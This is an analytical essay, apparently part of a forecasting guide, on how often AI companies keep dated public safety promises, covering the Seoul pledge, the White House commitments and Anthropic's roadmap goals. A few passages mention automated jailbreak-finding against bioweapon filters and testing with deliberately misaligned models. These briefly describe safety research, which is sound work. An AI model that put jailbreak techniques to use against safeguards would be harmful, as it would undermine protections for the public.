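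DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre counted a large cohort this way in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*. American law requires the organisations that run certain clinical trials to submit the results to a public registry within a year of the primary completion date, when the last participant is last checked for the main outcome. The researchers downloaded the whole registry on 16 September 2019. They excluded 16,650 trials that were covered by the rules but not yet due, and 666 that had official permission to report late, which left 4,209 trials.

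Organisations had reported 1,722 of these (40.9%) on time and 2,686 (63.8%) in total, including late reports. These counts are lenient, because the researchers left out any trial whose obligation to report was unclear and assumed the latest possible date when the registry gave only a month. The regulator could fine offenders more than $10,000 a day but had apparently not fined anybody, so a legal deadline evidently does not ensure punctual reporting when nobody enforces it.

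### Delivery curves for late promises

Some promised documents arrive after their deadline. By September 2019, organisations had reported results for 964 (39%) of the 2,487 trials that missed the deadline. That figure understates how many late reports eventually arrive, because some of the trials were only a few weeks overdue.

A delivery curve shows the estimated share of promises delivered by each point in time. The usual way to draw one is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers often use to estimate how long patients survive. The method uses each promise only for the period in which it could be observed.

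Suppose a scorer follows ten promises, and the lab delivers five by their due dates, leaving 1/2 of them open. One of the other five fell due only last week, so it's too early to know whether the lab will deliver it within a month. Of the four that fell due at least a month ago, the lab delivered one in the first month, leaving 3/4 open. One of the remaining three has been overdue for only five weeks. Of the last two, the lab delivered one in the second month, leaving 1/2 open. The estimated share still undelivered two months after the due date is 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 19%, so the estimated share delivered is 81%. Dividing the seven deliveries by ten would give 70%, but this treats the two recent promises as if they had already been open for two months. Leaving those two out would give 7/8, or 88%, but this ignores that both were late.

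The method assumes that recent promises will turn out like older ones. A scorer must keep promises that a lab has withdrawn in the calculation and count them as permanently undelivered. Treating them like promises that fell due last week would imply that many of them will still be delivered.

DeVito and colleagues drew such curves for the clinical trials. The median report came 424 days after the trial's completion date, 59 days past the deadline. Reporting rose sharply as the deadline approached, particularly among companies, but once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than a university or other non-commercial sponsor to leave it unreported. If AI labs behave the same way, a lab that has just missed a date is less likely to deliver soon than the rate of delivery before the deadline would suggest, because it no longer has a deadline to meet.

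A delivery curve will be too high if the list behind it leaves out promises that were never kept. Kendall, Rechberger and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, studied 255 trials of treatments for an aggressive brain cancer and found that 13% had reported within twelve months and 82.7% within five years. But they had first removed every trial with no results, so all 255 had eventually reported. If any of the removed trials were due, the share of all trials that reported on time must have been lower than 13%.

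The same choice undermines one of their conclusions. They found that 95.3% of the trials completed from 2017 onwards had reported within five years, compared with 73.6% of the earlier ones, and suggested that stricter rules had made reporting more timely. But they collected their data in May 2024, so a trial that ended in 2021 could be on the list only if it had reported within about three years, and would always count as a success. Stricter rules may have helped, but this comparison would show an improvement even if the rules had no effect.

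### How promises get onto the list

A scorer can also get the rate wrong by collecting promises from a source that reports one outcome more often than the other. Lu and colleagues found 12 press releases about emissions targets that companies had achieved and none about targets they had missed. A list built from those press releases would show a success rate of 100%.

The researchers found 14 news articles about achieved targets, and news coverage of three companies that missed their targets. If each article was about a different company, a list built from the news would show 14 successes out of 17, or 82%. This is slightly lower than the 88% among companies that reported an outcome, but with only three failures, the difference could easily be chance. More importantly, the list would still be too favourable because it would include none of the 320 disappeared targets.

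News coverage of AI labs is probably skewed further towards broken promises. OpenAI's computing pledge became well known because people familiar with the work said the company was not honouring it. A lab that publishes a routine report on the promised day gives journalists little to write about. Watchdogs' lists are skewed in the same way.

It is better to collect promises when companies make them. A scorer might choose a period, such as 2025, read everything the labs published in it, and write down every dated commitment before looking up any outcomes. Trial registries work on the same principle, because organisations register a trial before anyone knows the result. Dated copies in web archives help with pages that have since changed.

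This approach also benefits from companies wanting people to notice their promises. Lu (2025) reports that companies received better environmental scores and more favourable media coverage after announcing their 2020 targets, but suffered no significant penalty for missing them. Announcements are therefore much easier to find than outcomes. The list will still lack promises that executives made in private meetings, and perhaps some they made in interviews, but whether a promise is missing does not depend on whether the company later kept it.

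### Combining evidence from several labs

Even a well-made list may contain only a handful of promises from each lab. A forecaster can use each lab's own rate, which is very uncertain, or combine all labs into one rate, which hides any real differences between them. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each lab's rate towards the overall rate, furthest for labs with the shortest records.

Suppose Lab A has kept 17 of 20 promises, Lab B 9 of 12, and Lab C 2 of 8. Together they have kept 28 of 40, or 70%. A forecaster can pool these records with a beta-binomial model by adding the same number of imaginary promises, 70% of them kept, to each lab's real record. With ten imaginary promises, Lab C's estimated rate becomes (2 + 7)/(8 + 10), or 50%. A fourth lab that has just made its first promise has no record yet, so its estimated rate is 70%.

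| Lab | Record | Own rate | Pooled rate, 10 imaginary promises | Pooled rate, 2.3 imaginary promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 of 20 | 85% | 80% | 83% |
| B | 9 of 12 | 75% | 73% | 74% |
| C | 2 of 8 | 25% | 50% | 35% |
| D | None yet | – | 70% | 70% |

The right number of imaginary promises depends on how much labs differ in keeping their promises. If they are much alike, other labs' records are good evidence about the lab in question, and the number should be large. In the beta-binomial model, the number equals 1/ρ − 1, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of promises made by the same lab. A correlation of 0.3 gives 2.3 imaginary promises, and a correlation of about 0.09 gives ten.

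Three labs are too few to estimate that correlation well, but their records provide some evidence. A lab that kept 70% of its promises overall would keep two or fewer out of eight only about 1% of the time. Lab C is therefore probably less reliable than the others, and 35% is a better estimate for it than 50%. But if all eight of its promises fell due in the same month, one bad month could explain most of the failures, and the estimate should be closer to 70%.

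The 70% rate is open to question because Lab A made half of the promises used to calculate it. Weighting the three labs equally would give an overall rate of 62%, which would also be the forecast for Lab D.

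## The labs' record on joint pledges to governments

The best ready-made set of dated AI promises comes from a summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France. The companies all made the same promise with the same deadline, and anyone can check whether a document exists. The promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023 cover more topics but have no deadlines, so it is much harder to estimate a probability from them.

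### The Seoul deadline

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required "a safety framework focused on severe risks" and listed eight components. Among other things, each company had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and commit not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Four more companies (Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax) joined later. The French summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025).

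METR's public list of the frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included ten of the original 16 companies shortly after the summit. The dates below for companies that published early come from METR's *Published company policies* for Anthropic, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) for OpenAI and Google, and the reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) for Naver.

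| Company | First published | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Safety framework |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Safety framework, labelled "Beta" |
| Google | May 2024 | Safety framework |
| Naver | 2024 | Safety framework |
| Amazon | By February 2025 | Safety framework |
| Cohere | February 2025 | Safety framework |
| G42 | By February 2025 | Safety framework |
| Meta | By February 2025 | Safety framework |
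| Microsoft | By February 2025 | Safety framework |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 | Draft safety framework |
| IBM | By February 2025 | Summary of its existing AI governance |
| Samsung | By February 2025 | Safety framework for AI that runs on devices |
| Inflection AI | – | None |
| Mistral AI | – | None |
| Technology Innovation Institute | – | None |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | – | None |

Ten of the 16 companies, or 63%, published a framework. METR leaves out IBM and Samsung because their documents are not frameworks for managing severe risks, but a lenient grader could count them, which would raise the rate to 12 out of 16, or 75%. Some of the companies without a framework might argue that they had nothing to publish, since the pledge applies only to models about as capable as the best in the world. That argument is weak because all 16 voluntarily agreed to publish one.

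In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR still listed the same ten companies, so the rate for the original 16 had not changed. The latest check covers only two of the missing companies, Mistral and Z.ai. Neither had published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies. Mistral may have written one by now, because it has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. Doing so would not fulfil Mistral's promise in Seoul, which was to publish one.

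Counting the four companies that joined later, 12 out of 20 (60%) had published a framework by December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, as having broken their promise. Of the nine companies with no framework on METR's list just after the summit, METR has since added only Nvidia, which published within weeks. A forecaster should therefore be pessimistic about a company that is already several months late with a document of this kind.

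Three of the ten successes were very easy. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks before they signed, and Google published its framework in the same month. Of the 13 companies that still had to produce something, seven (54%) did so by the deadline. This lower figure is the better guide to whether a company will keep a promise to write a new document.

The five frontier labs (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) did better than the rest, and all published something in time. But only Meta and xAI had to start from nothing, and xAI's document was a draft, so this record is very little evidence of how frontier labs handle a deadline that requires new work.

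The whole cohort is also small. The Wilson interval for 10 out of 16 runs from 39% to 82%, and it should be wider because the 16 promises are not independent.

### xAI's draft and its late revision

xAI (2025) dated its eight-page draft 10 February 2025, the first day of the summit. The draft was to apply only to future models that the company had not yet started to develop. It named six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, such as practical virology and hacking, but gave the limit for each as "X%", with an example in brackets. xAI wrote that it would choose the real limits in a later version.

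The argument that xAI did not keep its Seoul promise is stronger than the argument that it did. The companies had promised to demonstrate how they were meeting their commitments, and xAI could not do that with a draft that covered none of its existing models and left most of its thresholds blank. A lenient grader could still count the promise as kept, because the draft was public and dealt with severe risks (weapons of mass destruction and loss of control), and the pledge allowed companies to change their approach over time. OpenAI's "Beta" label does not raise the same problem, because OpenAI was already using its framework to rate new models.

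In the draft, xAI also said that it planned to release an updated version "within three months", which meant by 10 May 2025. The Midas Project noticed that xAI had missed this deadline, and Çelebi (2025) reported it four days later in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. (xAI published the draft at the time of the Paris summit, not at the Seoul summit, as Çelebi says.) The revised framework from xAI (2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after the deadline.

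xAI (2025) reposted the draft in a file dated 20 February, which repeated the plan to publish a revision within three months. Counting from that date, the revision was due on 20 May and was still 92 days late. A grader might also object that xAI only said it "planned" to publish, so this promise needs a tag as a softer one, but xAI missed its stated date under any of these readings.

The revision contained two firm limits. xAI's models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and they must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure. The revision set no limit for any of the six tests with an "X%" in the draft. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment and that the framework reduces risk very little. This criticism doesn't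 matter for scoring when the update came out, but a scorer judging whether xAI delivered the thresholds it had put off would have to conclude that in August it had delivered only a small part of them.

### Counting what the frameworks contain

A week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025) published grades for all 16 original signatories. Six of them (38%) had publicly fulfilled every component of the promise, while the other ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

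These figures are easy to confuse with METR's, since METR found that ten companies had published and the Midas Project found that ten had fallen short. Meta and xAI are in both groups because they published something, but the Midas Project judged that it left out some of what they had promised.

The Midas Project is a watchdog, and "every component" is a demanding test that leaves a lot of room for judgement, so the result is worth checking against a source with less of a stake in it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025 edition) records which frameworks contain each of nine elements. Two of these, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting deployment, correspond closely to what the companies promised in Seoul. Seven of the original 16 companies (44%) had both (Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The pledge also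 required companies to stop developing a model if they could not make it safe enough. Amazon's framework had no such condition, so adding this requirement leaves six companies (38%).

The two strict counts give the same rate, but this is partly luck, because the companies that passed are not the same. Meta is among the six here but failed the Midas Project's test. Still, both methods suggest that well under half of the companies fully published what they had promised. By December 2025, METR had also found conditions for halting deployment in xAI's framework, which would raise the count of seven companies to eight, but that change came after the deadline.

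Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve published frameworks even more severely, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. These scores should not go into a base rate, since the companies never promised to meet aviation standards. Stelling and colleagues also found many frameworks too vaguely worded to tell whether a company was following them. A lab can therefore meet a deadline by publishing a document with hardly any new promises that forecasters can check.

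### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run a model.

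Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and awarded a point for each question if they found enough evidence to answer yes. The average score was 52%, according to the published abstract. (Other versions of the paper give 53% or 54%, but the individual scores add up to 252 points out of 480, or 52.5%.) OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of them scored zero.

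The researchers measured how far the companies had got with their commitments by 31 December 2024. The commitments had no due dates, so the same companies might have scored higher a year later without becoming any more reliable. It would therefore be a mistake to read the scores as a 52% chance that a company will keep its next promise, or an 83% chance that OpenAI will.

The scores are also averages over parts of promises, while a forecaster usually wants to know whether a company will do all of what it promised. The difference can be large, as the published scores for four of the commitments show:

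| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | 14 of 16 |
| Sharing safety information | 53% | At most 2 of 16 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 3 of 16 |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | 0 of 16 |

Every company, for instance, earned a point on information sharing for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information with the government. A 53% forecast that a company would fulfil the whole commitment would have been far too high.

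A company also scores zero on any question for which it has published no evidence. Wang and colleagues note that, apart from the commitment to public reporting, the companies never promised to publish such evidence. They defend the rule because companies made these promises in public and say they support transparency. But a company may score zero for protecting weights only because it keeps its defences secret, which can be reasonable, since details might help a thief. The 17% is therefore the share of security measures that companies demonstrated in public, and the share they carried out could be much higher. Secrecy is a poorer explanation for the 34% on rewards for reporting flaws, since people have to know about a reward to respond to it.

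Other choices raised the scores. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images because they made no models that produce them. Counting only the eight companies that made such models lowers the average from 92% to 84%. Under the rules for conditional promises, the other companies' full marks would not count. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for a helpful step even when they did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

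Two of the researchers scored every question separately, and then the whole team settled the differences. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. That is respectable for such vague promises (one question was whether a company "advances privacy"), but the disputed scores could in principle move the overall average by up to 24 percentage points.

The study may still help rank companies. Nine of its 16 companies also originally signed the Seoul pledge. All six that scored above 60% on the White House commitments published a safety framework by the Paris deadline. Of the three that scored lower, only Cohere, at 43%, did. IBM, at 53%, did not publish a framework that METR accepts. The sample is small, and the two measures overlap because the researchers used safety frameworks as evidence when scoring the companies. But the results suggest that a company with a long public record of safety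 work is more likely than others to publish the next document on time.

### Weakened promises to pause

A company can publish a framework on time and later remove its most important parts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, looked for such changes in the Summer 2026 edition of its index. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in six areas, weighing 37 indicators as they thought best. No company scored above a C+ overall.

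The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's withdrawal is the clearest case. According to the reviewers, OpenAI's revised framework lets it relax its requirements depending on what competitors do, and Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. One reviewer thought Anthropic's withdrawal had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

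The finding about the pause promises is more solid than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework. The grades depend on the judgement of seven people, who used no fixed weights and whose individual marks are confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several of them are prominent advocates who share the institute's worries about advanced AI. The institute also concedes that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves. For example, Anthropic's entry for the Seoul pledge relies on the company's own survey answer for the claim that it has put most of its framework into practice.

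Axios quoted a reply from only one company, Mistral, which had received the lowest score. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, because their customers add their own safety controls. The objection may be fair for some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised. Anthropic had already explained in February why it dropped its pause promise.

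The promises to pause had no dates, so this finding doesn't change the count of kept and missed deadlines, but it does affect how much a kept deadline is worth. The Seoul pledge allowed companies to change their approach if they publicly explained the changes and their reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. A scorer should therefore save a copy of each framework on its due date and grade that copy. Whether a lab later weakens the promises in it is a separate question. The record on promises to pause is poor so far, since four of the five labs in the index with a published framework have weakened theirs.

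### The range of rates

Only the Seoul pledge gives a rate at which companies met a date. The rate depends heavily on what counts as a safety framework:

| What counts as keeping the Seoul promise | Original signatories | Rate | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any document on AI safety or governance | 12 of 16 | 75% | 5 of 5 |
| A safety framework, even a draft | 10 of 16 | 63% | 5 of 5 |
| A safety framework already in use or ready for it | 9 of 16 | 56% | 4 of 5 |
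| A framework with thresholds and conditions for halting deployment | 7 of 16 | 44% | 4 of 5 |
| The same, plus conditions for halting development | 6 of 16 | 38% | 4 of 5 |
| Every component, as the Midas Project judged it | 6 of 16 | 38% | At most 3 of 5 |

The rules in the middle of the table are the most useful. To estimate the chance that an AI company will publish a promised document on time, whatever its quality, a forecaster can start from about 56% to 63%. If the document must also contain specific things the company would rather avoid, such as conditions for stopping its own work, about 38% to 44% is a better starting point.

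Both ranges are probably too low for the frontier labs. Treating the five labs as one group and adding ten imaginary promises kept at the overall rate, as in partial pooling, gives 64% if xAI's draft does not count and 75% if it does. These estimates apply to a single document that governments had requested and journalists and watchdogs were waiting to see. They are weak evidence about security projects or product releases.

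## One lab's dated safety goals, counted

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap includes several security projects, along with goals on misuse, alignment and policy. In February, Anthropic (2026) called the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets, and the company grades itself on them. A count of these goals therefore shows how often the company reports meeting its own targets, which may be more often than an outside grader would find.

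The roadmap is still good material for a scorer. Every goal has a target date, and Anthropic stated how confident it was about some of them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the wording of goals that the company has since finished, changed or retired, and a log on the roadmap page lists twelve changes between 2 April and 19 October 2026. This lets a scorer list the goals without relying on news coverage. The public version omits details that might reveal trade secrets or help attackers, but all full-time staff can read the full version, which makes it harder for the company to report a success that never happened.

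### Seven goals that have fallen due

By 6 December 2026, the original dates of seven goals had passed. Three of them concern "moonshots", long-shot research projects on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers. In one project, Anthropic is testing on a small scale how its staff would work under extreme security, for example on isolated networks. Phase 1 was to list the components this would need and do a first analysis of costs and timelines. The other project is inference verification, a way to check that an answer came from a particular set of model weights, so that the company would notice if an attacker had altered the model. The last goal in the table concerns Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave.

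| Goal | Original date (2026) | Stated confidence | What Anthropic reported | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three moonshot projects | 1 April | High | Began two "by April 2nd" | Unknown (at most a day late) |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April | High | Finished on 29 March | Kept |
| Within six weeks of that report, set a new goal or announce that there will be none | 10 May | – | Announced on 5 May that there would be none | Kept |
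| Phase 1 of the secure-environment project | 15 May | – | Changed the date on 5 May to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" it | Moved |
| Publish a policy roadmap | 1 July | – | Published a framework in June | Kept |
| Build a prototype of inference verification | 30 September | – | Finished on 30 September | Kept |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October | Moderate for some parts, high for others | Retired the goal on 19 October, partly achieved | Missed |

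The dates in Anthropic's log show when the company posted the news, which can be weeks after it finished the work. A scorer who relied on them would conclude that only one of the seven goals, the data-retention follow-up, was met on time, so the actual completion dates are worth looking for.

Judged by its publication date, Anthropic's policy roadmap was on time. Anthropic logged the goal as complete on 8 July, a week after the deadline, but the document it meant, the Advanced AI Framework from Anthropic (2026), is dated June. Digital Applied's *Anthropic’s AI Policy Blueprint* (2026) gives the day as 10 June, three weeks early. The contents also fit the goal fairly well. Anthropic had promised a "regulatory ladder" of requirements that get stricter as risk grows, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the framework as covering everything from transparency to government power to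 block dangerous releases. The framework would also fine companies in proportion to their worldwide revenue, with larger fines for repeat offenders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

No public source shows when the moonshot projects began. Anthropic wrote on 2 April that it had completed this goal "by April 2nd", which would be true whether the work started in March or that morning. With no grace period, one day could change the verdict, so this goal should be recorded as unknown.

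Phase 1 is a clear case of a moved date. Anthropic set the 15 May deadline on 2 April, then moved it on 5 May because it wanted the same people to work on a broader list of security improvements. It also said it had become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two. The new date still allowed it to meet its February goal of getting a working answer from each moonshot within six months. In October it reported that it had made the inventory and built test environments, but had not concentrated on physical security. A strict grader could therefore fault the result even against the later date.

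After the change, the roadmap's main text gave the wrong deadline for Phase 1. An earlier copy of Anthropic's page shows 15 September, which the company corrected to 30 September on 29 July. Anyone who had taken the deadline from the main text before then, instead of from the log, would have graded against the wrong date.

The Constitution goal had several parts. Anthropic reports that it kept the public Constitution up to date and published assessments of how well its models follow it. It also ran a new check on a sample of its training data, but stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It tested its own safety arguments with deliberately misaligned models, but "not as extensively as we had intended". Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the target date, so it counts as missed rather than withdrawn.

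Anthropic had already loosened one part of this goal. It originally planned to update the public Constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal change. On 10 July it changed this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new version, which usually makes the deadline later. It called the change a clarification. The change doesn't affect the verdict, but scorers need the original wording as well as the original date to catch revisions like this.

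### A lenient and a strict count

A lenient scorer, who accepts moved dates and Anthropic's own grades, would count 6 of the 7 goals as met, with the Constitution goal as the only failure. A strict scorer, who requires the whole goal by its original date but still relies on Anthropic's account of what it did, would count 4, or 5 if the moonshot projects had begun by 1 April.

The strict count could drop to 3, because it is debatable whether the prototype met its goal. Anthropic had promised a way of "provably" signing a model's outputs. It later replaced the term "provable inference" with "inference verification", saying the old name suggested too narrow an approach. It also wrote that it had "broadly achieved the second goal in full", which doesn't make clear whether the goal was fully met. Most graders would probably accept a working prototype that checks outputs against a set of weights,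 but a grader who insisted on the word "provably" might not.

Laplace's correction for small samples pulls all these rates towards 50%:

| Rule | Kept | Rate | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved dates and the company's own grades accepted | 6 of 7 | 86% | 78% |
| Original dates, moonshots begun on time | 5 of 7 | 71% | 67% |
| Original dates, moonshots begun a day late | 4 of 7 | 57% | 56% |
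| The same, with the prototype rejected | 3 of 7 | 43% | 44% |

The Wilson interval runs from 49% to 97% for the lenient count and from 25% to 84% for 4 out of 7. Both intervals are too narrow, because all seven goals come from one company within six months. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.3, the seven goals provide about as much information as two or three independent ones.

The score also depends on how the goals are divided. Anthropic promised to decide on next steps within two weeks of finishing Phase 1. It has reported what the next step was but not when it decided, so a scorer could add an eighth goal with an unknown verdict. Grouping the goals under the four headings Anthropic used in February would leave only data retention and policy fully on time, or 2 out of 4. Splitting the Constitution goal into its parts would raise the score, since Anthropic delivered most of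 them. The table counts each separately dated piece of work once, which is at least a rule that a scorer can apply without knowing the outcomes.

### How far to trust the self-grading

Outsiders can confirm only two of the successes, the policy framework and the announcement about data retention, because both are public. The evidence for the moved date and the missed goal is Anthropic's admissions, which are fairly credible because the company gains little by inventing a failure. The only evidence for the other three goals is Anthropic's statement that it wrote a report, began two projects and built a prototype.

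Anthropic has corrected a self-assessment before. Its first Risk Report, in February 2026, rated the danger from its models as very low. In August the company raised that rating to low after finding that it had overlooked the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The correction suggests that Anthropic is willing to publish bad news about itself, but it also shows that one of its grades was wrong for six months and that outsiders could not have known.

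The Risk Reports provide a further check on the roadmap, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires each one to cover changes to the roadmap and any goals the company failed to meet. The August report covered events only up to 15 July, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an outside review of these reports, had not asked for one, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The next report, due by the end of February 2027, should show whether Anthropic itself regards the retired Constitution goal as a failure.

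### The goal that finished early

Anthropic aimed to be better than outsiders at finding weaknesses in its safeguards by 1 January 2027, and it met that goal 87 days early, on 6 October. It had built an automated system to find jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into giving answers it should refuse. It compared the system with the outsiders who had tried to earn rewards for jailbreaks between April and September. The test used eight questions on each of three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had weeks or months.

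This looks like a convincing success, although the original goal mentioned both chemical and biological weapons and Anthropic reported a comparison only for biological ones. It stays out of the count until January, when two other goals are also due. One is the automated system for investigating attacks. The other is a central record of all critical AI development inside the company, which AI would search for signs of theft or sabotage. Adding the early success now would raise the strict count from 4 out of 7 to 5 out of 8, and the lenient count from 6 out of 7 to 7 out of 8, before either of the other two goals could count as missed. In January, all three will enter the count together, adding between one and three successes.

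### Stated confidence as a forecast

When Anthropic writes that it is "highly confident" of finishing a project, it is forecasting its own behaviour. It knows far more about the project than outsiders do, so its forecasts could be very useful if they are reliable.

Only three of the seven goals came with a stated confidence, which is so far too few to tell whether Anthropic judges its chances well. It was highly confident about the data-retention report, which it finished three days early, and about starting the moonshots, which it did no more than a day late. But two successes are weak evidence of good judgement, because if each goal had only a 60% chance, both would still have succeeded 36% of the time.

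The Constitution goal is more revealing because Anthropic gave different levels of confidence for different parts. It had only moderate confidence in using interpretability (methods for examining a model's internal workings) to assess its models, but high confidence in the rest of the assessment work. It used interpretability in all its recent system cards, but fell short on testing its safety arguments with misaligned models, which seems to belong to the high-confidence part. The shortfall was not a complete surprise, because Anthropic had warned in February that its tests so far were too limited to count as thorough.

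The early success with jailbreaks also came from a goal in which the company had only moderate confidence. There are too few cases to show that the company's confidence is misleading, but a forecaster has no good reason yet to give its "high" goals a much better chance than its "moderate" ones.

Anthropic also made a broader forecast, writing that it hoped and expected to meet its targets "on time or ahead of schedule". Read as a prediction about every goal, that was too optimistic under either count. The company could give percentages instead without revealing anything about its security.

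### Does a public date speed up the work?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy that introduced the roadmap, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) how a public goal is supposed to act as a "forcing function". He says a company will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of a standard it has publicly linked to safety, even if nothing compels it to comply.

Karnofsky's best example comes from Anthropic's earlier safety policy, which required protection against jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Engineers had to build filters into the live product, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests got blocked, and partners that sold access to the models had to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes the company would not have achieved this level of protection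 without a written requirement, though he is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

The same policy worked less well for security, where it led staff to concentrate on a handful of measures, such as limiting how much data can leave the company's systems. People understood its highest levels to require defences against attacks by states, which Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not build in time without something like a long pause. He concluded that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. For each goal in the roadmap, the company therefore asked the people it depended on if they thought it was doable.

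Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is defending a policy he designed, but he admits that flexibility to do the right thing is also "flexibility to do nothing", and that he can't be confident the roadmap will work.

The record so far somewhat supports his argument. Anthropic finished the data-retention report three days before its deadline, and says it completed both moonshot goals on 30 September, the day they were due. Finishing work close to a deadline suggests that the deadline matters to the people doing it. However, the company may simply have entered the moonshot goals' target date as their completion date.

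Phase 1 is evidence against the argument, because its public deadline did not stop Anthropic from moving its staff to another roadmap goal. Williams and Freund had suggested that the company promise minimum staffing or spending for its goals. Such a promise would have made it harder to take people off the project, or at least made the tradeoff visible.

Large safety efforts also happen without a published date. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic announced at the end of November that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. In May, Anthropic decided not to set another data-retention goal, explaining that other internal processes would provide enough pressure. Nobody has compared similar projects with and without public dates, so it is unclear how much the dates contribute.

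### Choosing easy goals

A company that sets its own goals can protect its record by choosing ones it is almost sure to meet. When the new policy appeared, Mowshowitz complained that "even the ambitious goals don't seem ambitious".

Four of the seven goals were fairly easy. Anthropic had to start at least one project, write an internal report, publish a policy paper, and either set a goal or announce that it wouldn't. It could miss the last one only by forgetting about it. The company met three of the four on time, and perhaps all four. The other three goals required more sustained work, and Anthropic finished only the prototype in full by its original date. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 67% to 83% for the easy goals and 40% for the harder ones.

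That difference is in the expected direction, but it may not be reliable. It rests on seven cases, and anyone who rates the difficulty of goals after learning the outcomes will tend to rate the failures as hard. The jailbreak goal was a research problem whose progress Anthropic had called hard to predict, but the company finished it almost three months early. It would be better to have two people rate the difficulty of each new goal on the day it appears.

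Easy goals make the record a poor guide to how safe a company is. They matter less to a forecaster, who can use results on past easy goals to predict results on new ones, as long as the mix of easy and hard goals stays the same. Anthropic's mix changed in October, when it retired its only dated alignment goal without replacing it and added two policy goals, one of which it can meet by explaining why it made no proposal. The security and monitoring goals due in 2027 are much more demanding. A single success rate for the whole roadmap would probably be too low for the new policy goals and too high for the rest.

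### Comparable goals at other labs

Anthropic hopes that other developers will publish their own goals, and Williams and Freund hoped so too. OpenAI announced a far more ambitious goal in July 2023, which was for its Superalignment team to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. That goal and the computing pledge are both due in July 2027. A scorer can also count xAI's late revision of its safety framework, but one or two promises are too few to estimate a rate for either OpenAI or xAI.

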